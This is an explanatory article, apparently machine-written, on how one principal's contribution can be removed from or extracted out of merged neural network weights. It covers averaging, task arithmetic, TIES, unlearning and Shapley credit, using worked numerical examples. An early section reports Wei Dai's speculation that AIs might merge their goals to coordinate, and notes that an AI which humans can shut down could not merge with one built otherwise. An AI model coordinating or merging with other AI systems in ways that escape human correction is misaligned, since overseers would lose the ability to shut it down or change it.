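# Separating one principal's contribution back out of merged neural network weights

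## What merging weights means and why a party might want to undo it

Model merging combines two or more neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a network's behaviour. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), estimates that roughly 30% of the models on a public leaderboard for open language models were made by merging. The aim is usually to combine skills. For example, someone might merge a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that can do both. But the models being combined may also serve different people.

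A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an AI model acts. Suppose Ana and Ben are principals, each with their own model. Ana runs a translation agency and has trained her model on years of client files. Ben has trained his on the paperwork of a freight company. They go into partnership and merge their models because they think one shared model would serve them better than two that keep exchanging messages. A year later, Ana wants to leave. Perhaps the partnership has failed, or her clients object that their files helped shape a model Ben now keeps, or she thinks the shared model serves Ben's business better than hers.

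She might be asking for either removal or extraction. Removal means taking her contribution out of the merged model, which Ben continues to use. Extraction means recovering her own model from the merged one. If she kept a copy of her old model, she does not need extraction, but Ben's merged model still contains her contribution.

### Dai's merger of goals

The idea that AIs might merge instead of trading with each other is older than the merging of language models. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) started with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when managers pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

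Dai argued that two AIs have the same choice, and that merging should appeal more to them than to corporations. They can build a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their two utility functions (a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it), and give it all their information and physical assets. The new AI has no other goals, so the agency costs do not recur. The two AIs need to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and speculated that any society of AIs might end up merging into a single one.

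Less than two months later, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described cases where one side would refuse to merge. One AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise; another has the same goal for staples. A merged AI that maximizes the combined score will put everything into whichever goal has even a slightly better chance. The AI with the worse chance knows the odds, so it will refuse to merge. If it had learned the odds only after merging, it would be in Ana's position. The merged AI would already hold all the assets, and neither message describes a way out.

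Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, brings in human principals. It points out that an AI built so that a human can shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with an AI that was not built that way. This post is also about whether to enter a merger.

In Dai's merger, the founders explicitly agree on a weighted average of their goals, and the third AI can be built in any way that pursues it. Averaging two networks' weights is different because nobody states a goal. A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, so weights halfway between Ana's and Ben's need not produce behaviour halfway between what Ana and Ben want. Dai's method of comparing the two forms of cooperation by their disadvantages still applies, but Dai's list omits the disadvantages of leaving.

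### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

A large language model has billions of weights. During training, a program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats the process with the next batch. Each final weight is therefore its starting value plus the sum of a very large number of small changes, and each change depended on the values that earlier changes had given to all the weights in the network.

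Few people start from random numbers. A developer trains a base model once, at great expense, and others continue the training on their own material, a step known as fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A popular cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or *LoRA* (2021), leaves the base weights frozen and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Where the base has a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model uses

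W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, α is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is a small number such as 16. A square matrix of side 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while its two rank-16 factors have about 131,000 between them. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the method could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Ana's adapter is a small separate file for as long as nobody multiplies out B and A and adds the product to the base.

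Either way, a simple subtraction isolates what fine-tuning did. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, number by number:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base.

Adding the task vector τ to the base model gives exactly the fine-tuned model. For an adapter, τ equals (α/r)·BA on the matrices that have an adapter and zero everywhere else (McClendon, 2026, *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*).

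### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

This example uses a network with only three weights. The base model is (1.0, 2.0, −1.0). Ana's fine-tuning changes it to (1.6, 1.6, −0.9), and Ben's changes it to (0.8, 1.9, −0.5). The table shows the task vectors, calculated by subtracting the base from each fine-tuned model, and below them the merged models that three common recipes produce.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
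|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Ana's task vector | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Ben's task vector | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 1.2 | 1.75 | −0.7 |
| Merged by task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Merged by TIES, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

Plain averaging takes the mean of the two models at each weight, which comes to the same thing as adding half of each task vector to the base. Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling coefficient λ and adds the result to the base:

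θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_Ana + τ_Ben).

With two parties and λ = ½, this equals plain averaging. In practice, people try several values of λ on held-out data and keep the best. Both methods are linear merges, meaning they only add or average task vectors with fixed coefficients.

Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, each fine-tuned for one of eight tasks, such as telling car models apart or reading traffic signs. They measured a merged model's accuracy on each task as a percentage of the accuracy of the classifier fine-tuned for that task. Merges of two task vectors averaged 98.9%, and the best merge of all eight reached 91.2%.

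The loss grows with the number of models partly because their changes get in each other's way. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced this to two causes. A weight that matters a great deal to one model may have drifted a little, to no purpose, in the others, and averaging then dilutes the change that mattered. Or two models need the same weight to move in opposite directions and the changes cancel. Their recipe, TIES, has three steps before the final addition:

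1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute size (the top 20% in the standard setting) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving positive entries and the surviving negative entries across all models. The side with the greater total wins.
3. Average those that agree. For each weight, take the mean of the surviving entries that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros and the losing side.

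The method then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base weights. In the three-weight example, suppose trimming keeps two of the three entries in each task vector. Ana's becomes (0.6, −0.4, 0) and Ben's becomes (−0.2, 0, 0.5). Their entries for the first weight have opposite signs, and the positive sign is chosen because 0.6 is larger than 0.2, so the merged change is 0.6. For each of the other two weights, only one party has an entry left, and it is kept unchanged. Ben's −0.2 is missing from the result, and details like this determine whether anyone can subtract a contribution exactly.

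In Yadav and colleagues' experiments with the language model T5-large, separate specialist models averaged 88.8 points. Merging them by plain weight averaging scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9, with the last two using validation data to choose their settings. A single model trained on all the tasks' data together scored 88.1. A merge can therefore leave every contributor worse off, apart from any difficulty in withdrawing later.

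### Why the parties need a common base

All three recipes rely on weight number 5,000,000 doing the same job in Ana's model as in Ben's, which is not the case for networks trained independently from random starting points. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their incoming and outgoing connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. If unit 1 responds to dates and unit 2 to names in one network, and the other network has them the other way round, averaging produces two units that each respond weakly to both.

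Fine-tuning from a shared base mostly avoids this, because the units keep the roles they acquired in the base. It also keeps the models close together, which limits how much averaging can increase the loss. Song and Zheng give a standard bound in which the loss of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. Doubling the distance quadruples this limit. There are methods for matching the units of unrelated networks, and Crisostomi's thesis introduces one that aligns several networks at once. In practice, though, merging large language models means merging fine-tunes of one base.

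Models trained from the same base can still merge poorly. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates worked answers. In the reinforcement method, a model attempts problems, an automatic checker scores its answers, and training makes the successful kind of answer more likely. Two reinforcement-trained maths models, each with 7 billion weights, had a mean score of 76.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Simply averaging their weights produced a model that scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the base model both started from. The team also merged a maths model with a coding model, each with 1.5 billion weights. The merged model scored 15.2% on a programming test, down from the coding model's 36.6%.

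Their supervised pair of 7-billion-weight models did much better, with the merged model scoring 71.9% on MATH against an average of 58.5% for its parents. That comparison makes supervised training look somewhat better than it should, because one parent had fallen to 45.5% and the merged model only returned to about the base model's level. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the merged model beat both parents.

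Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the task vectors. Reinforcement learning left between 47% and 86% of the weights in their 7-billion-weight models practically unchanged, and the changes to two such models were nearly perpendicular to each other. They suggest that each training run finds its own narrow shortcut, which averaging then breaks.

Other results from the same summer point the opposite way. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained supervised and reinforcement-learned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks and merged them in pairs. With TIES, the reinforcement-learned models lost 7.1% of their performance on average and the supervised ones lost 19%. The reinforcement-learned models also did better with three other merging methods. McClendon merged two reinforcement-trained specialists for interactive digital tasks in simulated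 apps and found no clear difference in performance between the merged model and one trained on both specialists' data. However, with 168 test tasks and success rates of 12% to 16%, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The two task vectors were also nearly perpendicular, so perpendicularity alone is not enough to ruin a merge.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the models had different origins. Ren and colleagues trained all their own models under a common recipe, as did McClendon. Wu and colleagues downloaded published models, which various teams had trained on different data and often with different algorithms. Ana's and Ben's models are more like the downloaded ones, because Ana and Ben trained them separately and for their own purposes.

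### Pooling data and imitating several teachers

People also use "merging" for two procedures that involve little or no arithmetic on finished weights. Ana and Ben could pool their data and train one model on all of it. Or they could use distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate both of theirs. The student generates an answer, whichever of their models was trained on the subject supplies its own probabilities for each next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those.

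Large developers use distillation heavily. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports distilling more than ten specialist teachers into a single student. *K2-Horizon* (2026) instead merges the weights of its reinforcement-trained specialists. For most of the weights, it averages the changes that several specialists share and keeps changes made by only one at full strength. How the methods compare depends on the subject matter. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), which tested all three side by side, weight merging matched or beat the specialists in the reasoning subjects, but the share of a specialist's gain that survived varied by domain.

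The gap can be very wide when the specialists have moved far from their common starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of six specialists' average improvement a combined model retained. Each specialist had gone through large-scale supervised training and then reinforcement learning. Plain averaging retained 24.1%, task arithmetic 37.1% and TIES 42.3%. The paper's own recipe, built around distillation, retained 97.0%. That recipe starts with a plain average of the shared starting model and all six specialists, and the main distillation stage did worse without this step (71.4% instead of 91.3%). So a model may be merged early on and then learn a great deal more in later training.

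The procedures differ in what a departing party could remove. In a weight merge, Ana's contribution starts as an explicit list of numbers, her task vector. Training on pooled data never produces such a list, because every update from her files starts from weights that Ben's files have already changed. A student model trained purely by imitation may learn to answer like Ana's model without ever having held her numbers. If clean separation is possible with any of these procedures, it is most likely with weight merging.

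### The question in two parts

How fully a merged model can be separated again depends on what counts as Ana's contribution, how the models were merged, which files were kept, and whether the merged model has been trained further since. Most of the evidence comes from small models and from experiments in which tasks or datasets stand in for principals. These experiments involve no confidential client files or disputes between parties, so they can show whether a skill, such as classifying traffic signs, can be removed from a model, but they provide little evidence about whether a departing party would be satisfied.

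Merging weights is not necessarily harder to reverse than message coordination, in which models keep separate weights and exchange only text or other outputs. If Ana and Ben had kept their models separate, Ana could stop sending messages and keep her own model intact, but Ben would still have whatever her model had already sent his. If Ben's model had trained on those messages, they would have influenced its weights too, and that influence might be hard to remove. If they had merged their models, Ana might still have her task vector on file, which could help to subtract her contribution.

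## What counts as one principal's contribution

Before anyone can take Ana's contribution out of the merged model, she and Ben need to agree on what it is. There are three plausible answers:

1. Her task vector, the list of numbers she handed in.
2. Her effect, which is the merged model minus the retrained reference. The retrained reference is the model that the same procedure would have produced had she never taken part.
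3. Her knowledge, meaning the facts, skills and habits her model brought, whoever else also brought them.

Ana and Ben's three-weight network shows that Ana's task vector can differ from her effect. Her task vector was (+0.6, −0.4, +0.1) and Ben's was (−0.2, −0.1, +0.5). The retrained reference is the result of running each recipe again with only Ben's model as input. Despite the name, this requires no retraining here, because Ben trained his model without Ana.

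| Recipe | Merged model | Retrained reference | Ana's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (1.4, 1.5, −0.4) | (0.8, 1.9, −0.5) | (+0.6, −0.4, +0.1) |
| Plain averaging | (1.2, 1.75, −0.7) | (0.8, 1.9, −0.5) | (+0.4, −0.15, −0.2) |
| TIES, λ = 1 | (1.6, 1.6, −0.5) | (0.8, 2.0, −0.5) | (+0.8, −0.4, 0) |

With task arithmetic, Ana's effect is exactly her task vector, but with plain averaging it is not even a multiple of that vector. Her fine-tuning raised the third weight by 0.1, yet her effect on that weight is −0.2 because including her model halved the contribution of Ben's much larger change. With TIES, her effect on the first weight is larger than the change she submitted because including her model also caused Ben's −0.2 to be discarded. Her effect on the third weight is zero because trimming removed her change.

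The retrained reference also depends on what counts as "the same procedure". Suppose Ana and Ben tried several values of λ and chose ½, but Ben alone would have chosen 1. If the procedure includes choosing λ, Ana's effect is the same as in the plain averaging row. If λ is fixed at ½, her effect is half her task vector. It would help them to agree before merging whether the procedure includes choosing λ.

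Nothing in the table says what Ana's knowledge is. To find that out, someone has to test how the models behave.

### Facts that both parties taught

Suppose the customs authorities introduced a new form last spring, and both Ana's client files and Ben's paperwork explain how to fill it in. Both models learned this before the merger. If Ana had never taken part, the merged model would still contain this information, so her effect on this piece of knowledge is close to zero. But it is also part of her knowledge, and removing her knowledge would mean removing something that Ben's model learned from his own files.

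Ben's effect is also close to zero, although the model would contain no information about the form if neither had taken part. Leaving out one party at a time can therefore miss something that two parties both supplied.

The same ambiguity exists in machine unlearning, which develops methods for removing the influence of some training data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can identify the weights that hold one document, so removing its influence is unlike deleting an entry from a database. Success is usually judged by comparison with a new model trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

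Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the field has been using one word for two goals. Untraining cancels the influence of a particular list of examples, the forget set. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples illustrate, including what the model learned about it from other examples. Write A(D) for the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, S for the forget set, and S_full for every example of the concept in D. The two targets are then

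untraining: A(D without S)

unlearning: A(D without S_full).

If S is Ana's client files, untraining corresponds to removing her effect on the model, and unlearning corresponds to removing the knowledge she contributed. The two goals are the same when she supplied every example of the concept.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because there are few other stars. After unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong.

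The effect of untraining depends on how unusual the examples are. The paper measures an example's influence on itself as the probability that the model classifies it correctly after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. A picture of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, since no model would predict that label without having seen it, while an ordinary picture of a cat scores low. By this measure, removing Ana's effect would mostly remove what was peculiar to her files, such as one client's private vocabulary, and leave what the model could have learned from any translation agency's files. Her clients probably care most about the material peculiar to her files.

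*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures in 100 classes, five of which were kinds of tree, and treated a random half of the 2,500 tree pictures as the part to remove. The original model classified 99.9% of that half correctly. A model retrained without it still classified 71% correctly, because it had learned about trees from the other half. On tree pictures that neither model had seen, the original model's accuracy was 74% and the retrained model's was 66%. When training started from a pretrained model, leaving out that half made almost no difference to accuracy on new tree pictures.

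The paper's own removal method targets whatever the chosen pictures have in common. It cut accuracy on both halves to between 67% and 74%, while retraining kept accuracy on the retained half at 99.9% or more. If the two halves had come from Ana and Ben, removing Ana's contribution would also have removed part of what the model learned from Ben's pictures. The experiment used one jointly trained model, with halves of a dataset standing in for the parties, but the same conflict would arise in a merged model.

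It is also hard to say where a person's knowledge ends. Bogen and colleagues discuss removing "Spiderman" from an image generator. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures would leave pictures of people in Halloween costumes, and the model may still draw the character. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than anyone intended. Ana's knowledge could likewise mean her clients' secrets, legal translation, or good German. For a very general ability, there may be no set of examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection as an example and exclude such cases from their definition of unlearning.

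The retrained reference is therefore the better target for removal. It leaves Ben with what he would have had without Ana, and nobody has to decide where a concept begins and ends. But it gives Ana less than she might expect. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model retrained without one person's records can still reveal something about that person's health by combining details in the user's question with patterns learned from similar people. Likewise, Ben's model might output something true about one of Ana's clients even if her files had never influenced it.

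If Ana wants to prevent that, she is asking for suppression. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), uses this term for methods that restrict what a model outputs but may leave the information inside it. An example is a filter that blocks any answer naming her clients. The filter has to recognize their names, so Ben would have to keep a list of the clients she wants forgotten.

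### When two models are the same

A removal method has to come close enough to the retrained reference, and there are several ways to measure that. Ren, Xing and colleagues define success by outputs: the distribution of the model's answers should be as close as possible to that of the retrained model. The stricter definition that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss compares weights. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, and two retrainings can end up far apart in their weights, as Tang and colleagues found. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let U be the model that a removal method produces, and let R be any set of possible weights. The method meets the standard if, for every R,

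Pr[A(D without S) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U is in R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Here, ε and δ are small numbers that set the tolerance. If both are zero, the method produces each possible model exactly as often as retraining would.

Merging finished models can be much simpler. If Ben's task vector is saved and the merging recipe has no randomness, the retrained reference is a single set of weights, and exact removal means producing those weights.

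### Abilities that appear only in combination

Suppose Ana and Ben test their models on foreign-language freight contracts, which require both translation skills and knowledge of shipping. The scores are out of 100.

| Contributions in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (base model) | 10 |
| Ana's only | 30 |
| Ben's only | 25 |
| Both | 70 |

Adding Ana's contribution to the base model gains 20 points. Adding it when Ben's is already there gains 45. The difference of 25 is the interaction between them:

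70 − 30 − 25 + 10 = 25.

These 25 points belong to neither party alone. One way to divide them is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. Ana's share is (20 + 45)/2 = 32.5 and Ben's is (15 + 40)/2 = 27.5, which add up to the 60 points that the merged model gained over the base model.

For n parties, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

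where S runs over every group that party i could join, |S| is the number of parties in S, and v is the score of the model built from a group. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the rule to teams of language models, lists four conditions that single it out. The shares add up to the value the full group creates, interchangeable models get equal credit, a model that never changes any outcome gets nothing, and the shares add up when several games are combined.

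The Shapley value is useful for dividing income from the merged model, but it is a poor target for removal. Subtracting Ana's 32.5 points would leave a score of 37.5. No combination of the parties produces that score, and Ben would still have 12.5 points more than he could have had without her. Subtracting only the 20 points her model gains on its own would leave him with all of the interaction.

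Removing Ana should take away all 25 points of the interaction, so that Ben's model scores 25, like the retrained reference. If Ben left instead, the score should fall to 30, and Ana's model would also lose the whole interaction. The losses, 45 and 40 points, add up to more than the 60 points gained because each includes the interaction.

Ben could fairly object to losing something his model helped produce. He and Ana could agree in advance that he may keep it, or that she will compensate him. But a model that keeps those 25 points still depends on what Ana brought, so she has not been fully removed from it.

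The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In ratios, Ana's contribution multiplies the base score by 3 and Ben's multiplies it by 2.5. One might then expect the two together to reach 75, so a score of 70 would fall slightly short. The scale doesn't affect the target for removal, which is the retrained reference itself.

### How often merged models gain from the combination

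*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a real, smaller-scale counterpart to this example, using two adapters for Llama-7b, one trained on maths and one on code. The model had to solve 1,319 word problems with awkwardly large numbers by writing a short program for each. The base model solved 5.9%, the code adapter 8.0%, the maths adapter 14.2% and the combination 21.1%. The interaction is 4.8 points, and the Shapley shares are 10.7 points for maths and 4.5 for code.

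Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that about 5% of the problems could not be solved by either adapter alone. This assumes that each adapter could still solve every problem the base model could. Without that assumption, the problems solved by one adapter or the other could total up to 22.2%, more than the merged model solved. Prabhakar and colleagues also learned the merging coefficients in a short extra training step on a mixture of both datasets, which worked better than fixed coefficients. Some of the gain may therefore come from the merging procedure and not from either adapter.

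Large gains of this kind seem to be uncommon. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged published fine-tunes of four base models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably beat both the base model and every fine-tune in the merge, and its average improvement was generally less than 1%.

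The choice of coefficients can decide whether merging produces a gain. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) merged 8-billion-parameter models specialized in calling software tools. The best of the five models scored 72.4% on a public leaderboard. An equal average of all five scored 69.8%, while an average of three, with coefficients of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, scored 76.5%. That last score may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the models and coefficients using scores from the same leaderboard. A merged model can also beat every ingredient without having a positive interaction. In Ana and Ben's example, a merged score of 40 would beat both of them but fall short of the 45 they would reach if their separate gains added up.

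A party's effect can also be negative, for example when changes cancel each other out, which *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) calls interference. When Wu and colleagues merged a maths model with a coding model, the maths model's effect on the programming score was −21.4 points, so removing it should improve the remaining model's programming.

Ana also can't show what she contributed by pointing to how good her own model is. *Acoustic Model Optimization over Multiple Data Sources* (2024), a paper on merging speech recognizers, notes that a model with a low error rate on its own may not improve the merged one. The paper instead uses Shapley values, estimated from merges of randomly chosen groups of models. Computing them exactly requires a score for every possible group, which for ten parties means 1,024 groups, including the empty one.

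### Removal and extraction

Removal and extraction have different target models. In the freight example, removal should leave Ben with the retrained reference, which scores 25, while extraction should give Ana back the base model plus her task vector, which scores 30. Which of these is needed when Ana leaves depends on whether she kept a copy of her model and on what Ben does next.

| | Ben needs a version without her | Ben may keep the merged model, or deletes it |
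|---|---|---|
| Ana has a copy of her model | Removal | Neither |
| Ana has lost her copy | Removal and extraction | Extraction |

For example, if Ana leaves on good terms but has lost her old files in a server failure, she needs only extraction. If the partnership closes and both partners delete the merged model, she needs only a backup of her own model.

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. Ana could recover her model perfectly and leave Ben's copy of the merged model unchanged. If Ben still has his original model, he can go back to it without anyone reconstructing Ana's. Ana may even hope that extraction is impossible, because if she can recover her model from the merged weights alone, Ben can too, since he has the same weights.

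### Conflicting uses of "unmerging"

Researchers already use "unmerging" in other ways, though it would be a natural word for this. Tang and colleagues use it for splitting a single model's task vector into a part to forget and a part to keep. That model was trained on all the data together, not merged from separately trained models, and they say explicitly that the word describes their objective, not how the model was made.

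*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alters a model to prevent anyone from merging it successfully, which is almost the opposite of separating a contribution after a merge. Its method, MergeLock, relies on the fact that attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, multiply pairs of weight matrices. Multiplying one matrix in a pair by an invertible matrix, and the other by the inverse, changes the weights but not their product.

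To see why this spoils a merge, suppose Ana's and Ben's models both contain the pair 2 and 6, whose product is 12. Ana changes hers to 20 and 0.6, which also gives 12, so her model works as before. But averaging the two pairs gives 11 and 3.3, whose product is 36.3. Adding a model locked this way cut the merged model's performance by more than 95% in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. Someone with the secret matrices can restore the original weights. Locking could protect Ana from a merge she never agreed to, but it would not help her remove her contribution from one she had already joined.

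## Exact subtraction when records are kept

Suppose a third partner, Carla, joins Ana and Ben, and the three merge their models by plain averaging. At one weight, Carla's task vector has the entry 3, Ben's has −1 and Ana's has 4, so the merged change is their average, 2. When Ana leaves, Ben and Carla multiply the average by three to recover the total, subtract her 4 and divide by two:

(3 × 2 − 4)/2 = (6 − 4)/2 = 1.

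The average of 3 and −1, the value without Ana's entry, is also 1. Repeating the calculation at every weight produces the retrained reference. The final division is necessary because if Ben and Carla only subtracted Ana's share of the average, they would get 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, with their own entries still divided among three people.

For n parties whose task vectors have the average τ̄, the average without Ana is

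(n·τ̄ − τ_Ana)/(n − 1).

Task arithmetic with a fixed λ is even simpler, requiring only that λτ_Ana be subtracted from the merged weights. Neither calculation requires Ben's or Carla's task vector. Because models with identical weights behave identically, the subtraction also removes every ability that depended on Ana's contribution, even though nobody has listed those abilities.

### Conditions for exactness

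Subtraction removes Ana's contribution exactly only if the coefficients do not depend on her model. If the partners tuned them with her model present, its influence on the coefficients remains after her vector is subtracted. With task arithmetic, Ben and Carla can correct this by searching for a new λ, because the subtraction leaves them a multiple of the sum of their two vectors. If each party had its own coefficient, Ben and Carla would need their separate vectors to tune again.

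The parties must also have trained independently. *FedShard* (2025) states this condition for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. A saved update remains usable after a client leaves only if that client's data influenced neither the training that produced the update nor the model that training started from. If Ben had started fine-tuning from an early version of Ana's model, his task vector would contain some of her influence, and subtracting her task vector would not remove it. Pooled training never meets the condition because, as Tang and colleagues note, joint fine-tuning is not additive.

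Nobody may train the merged model further, since later updates would depend on weights that Ana helped set. Finally, someone must still have her task vector or be able to reproduce it exactly. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) includes such records in its definition of exact removal, where training produces both a model and a saved state, and the removal method uses both.

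If only Ana has a copy of her vector, Ben and Carla would want to check that the file she brings back is the one they merged. They could record the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, on the day of the merge and compare it with the hash of the file she returns.

### Rounding error

Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits, so even a correct formula can leave a small error. With three significant digits, 1.23 + 45.6 comes to 46.8 instead of 46.83, and subtracting 45.6 again gives 1.20 instead of 1.23. The order of addition can also change the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) because the computer rounds after each step, and that different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders.

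The error can be large compared with what fine-tuning changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. Keeping the total of the task vectors in a separate, more precise file is therefore safer than relying on the merged weights. Ben and Carla can get a result identical to the last bit by converting the task vectors to whole-number multiples of some tiny unit before merging, because whole-number addition is exact in any order as long as the totals fit in the available space. They could also save their own vectors and repeat the merge without Ana.

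### How a sign vote breaks subtraction

Subtraction is less likely to be exact with the merging methods that perform better. Suppose the partners use TIES, and after trimming, Ana's entry at some weight is 3 while Ben's and Carla's are both −1. TIES keeps the sign with the larger total magnitude, which is positive by 3 to 2, and averages only the entries with that sign, so the merged change is 3. Subtracting Ana's 3 leaves 0, but if Ben and Carla had merged without her, the result would have been −1.

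The problem arises because Ana's entry determined whether Ben's and Carla's entries counted. Trimming doesn't cause it, since how each party's vector is trimmed depends only on that vector. Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between two models, and the share of weights with a conflict grew as they merged more models.

TIES can still be undone by keeping everyone's task vectors and rerunning the recipe without the one being removed. Keeping four numbers for each weight would also be enough: the sum and count of the positive entries that survive trimming, and the sum and count of the negative ones. In this example, the positive sum is 3, from one entry, and the negative sum is −2, from two. Taking out Ana's 3 leaves no positive entries, and −2 divided by 2 gives the correct −1. These records take up about as much space as four models, however many parties there are. The merged model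 alone is not enough, because it contains only the 3.

Suitable totals can even make removal exact for some models trained on pooled data. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, leave a base network unchanged and train only a final layer on top of it. The base turns each input into a list of numbers, its features f, and the layer predicts the label y from them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The best weights for that layer are

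W = (S + γI)⁻¹G, where S = Σ f fᵀ and G = Σ f yᵀ.

Here, γ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The data enter only through the sums S and G, so subtracting Ana's terms from both removes her contribution.

Ana and Ben each contribute one example to a model with one feature and γ = 1. Ana's example has f = 1 and y = 2, and Ben's has f = 2 and y = 2. The joint weight is (2 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1. Removing Ana's terms gives 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, exactly the weight Ben would have got alone. Subtracting Ana's own weight, 2/(1 + 1) = 1, from the joint weight would incorrectly leave 0.

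On four image and text benchmarks, the results matched full retraining to within a relative error of 10⁻⁹. The method cannot remove anything from the base network, and most fine-tuning has no such formula for the final weights.

### SIFT-Masks

In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) designed a merge that allows individual models to be subtracted later, and tested it with hundreds of parties. They fine-tuned a separate model for each task. In several datasets a task was one person's posts, which is closer to a principal than a task like reading traffic signs. The main experiments used models with 700 million to 1.5 billion weights. After adding up the task vectors, the team discarded the individual models to save space.

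A plain merge of this kind is easy to undo but may be of little use. The TOFU dataset contains questions about 200 invented authors. Before any fine-tuning, GPT2-XL scored 11.1 out of 100 on these questions, based on the probability it assigned to the correct answers. After Kuo and colleagues merged 200 models, each fine-tuned on one author, the score was still 11.1. Facts about one author are of little help with another, and averaging had shrunk each author's task vector to a two-hundredth of its size. Plain merging worked better where the parties had more in common. When the team merged models for 500 Twitter users, accuracy at classifying the sentiment of their posts rose from 73.4% to 78.3%.

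Earlier methods recover some of the lost performance by giving each party a mask, a list of yes-or-no marks, one per weight. The party's model uses the merged change where the mark is yes and the base weight where it is no. One such method, TALL-masks, marks a weight yes for party t if

|τ_t| ≥ λ_t · |τ_total − τ_t|,

where λ_t is a threshold. In other words, it keeps the weights where the party's own change is large compared with everyone else's combined. This ties the masks together. When Ana leaves, τ_total changes, so everyone else's masks need recalculating. That requires their individual task vectors, and if nobody saved those, it means retraining every remaining model.

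Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, avoids this by settling the signs before anyone trains:

1. Draw a random sign, plus or minus, for each weight. All parties use the same list.
2. After every step of a party's fine-tuning, reset to zero any change that has the wrong sign.
3. At the end, mark the weights whose change is not zero. These marks are the party's mask.
4. Add up the task vectors and keep the total and the masks.
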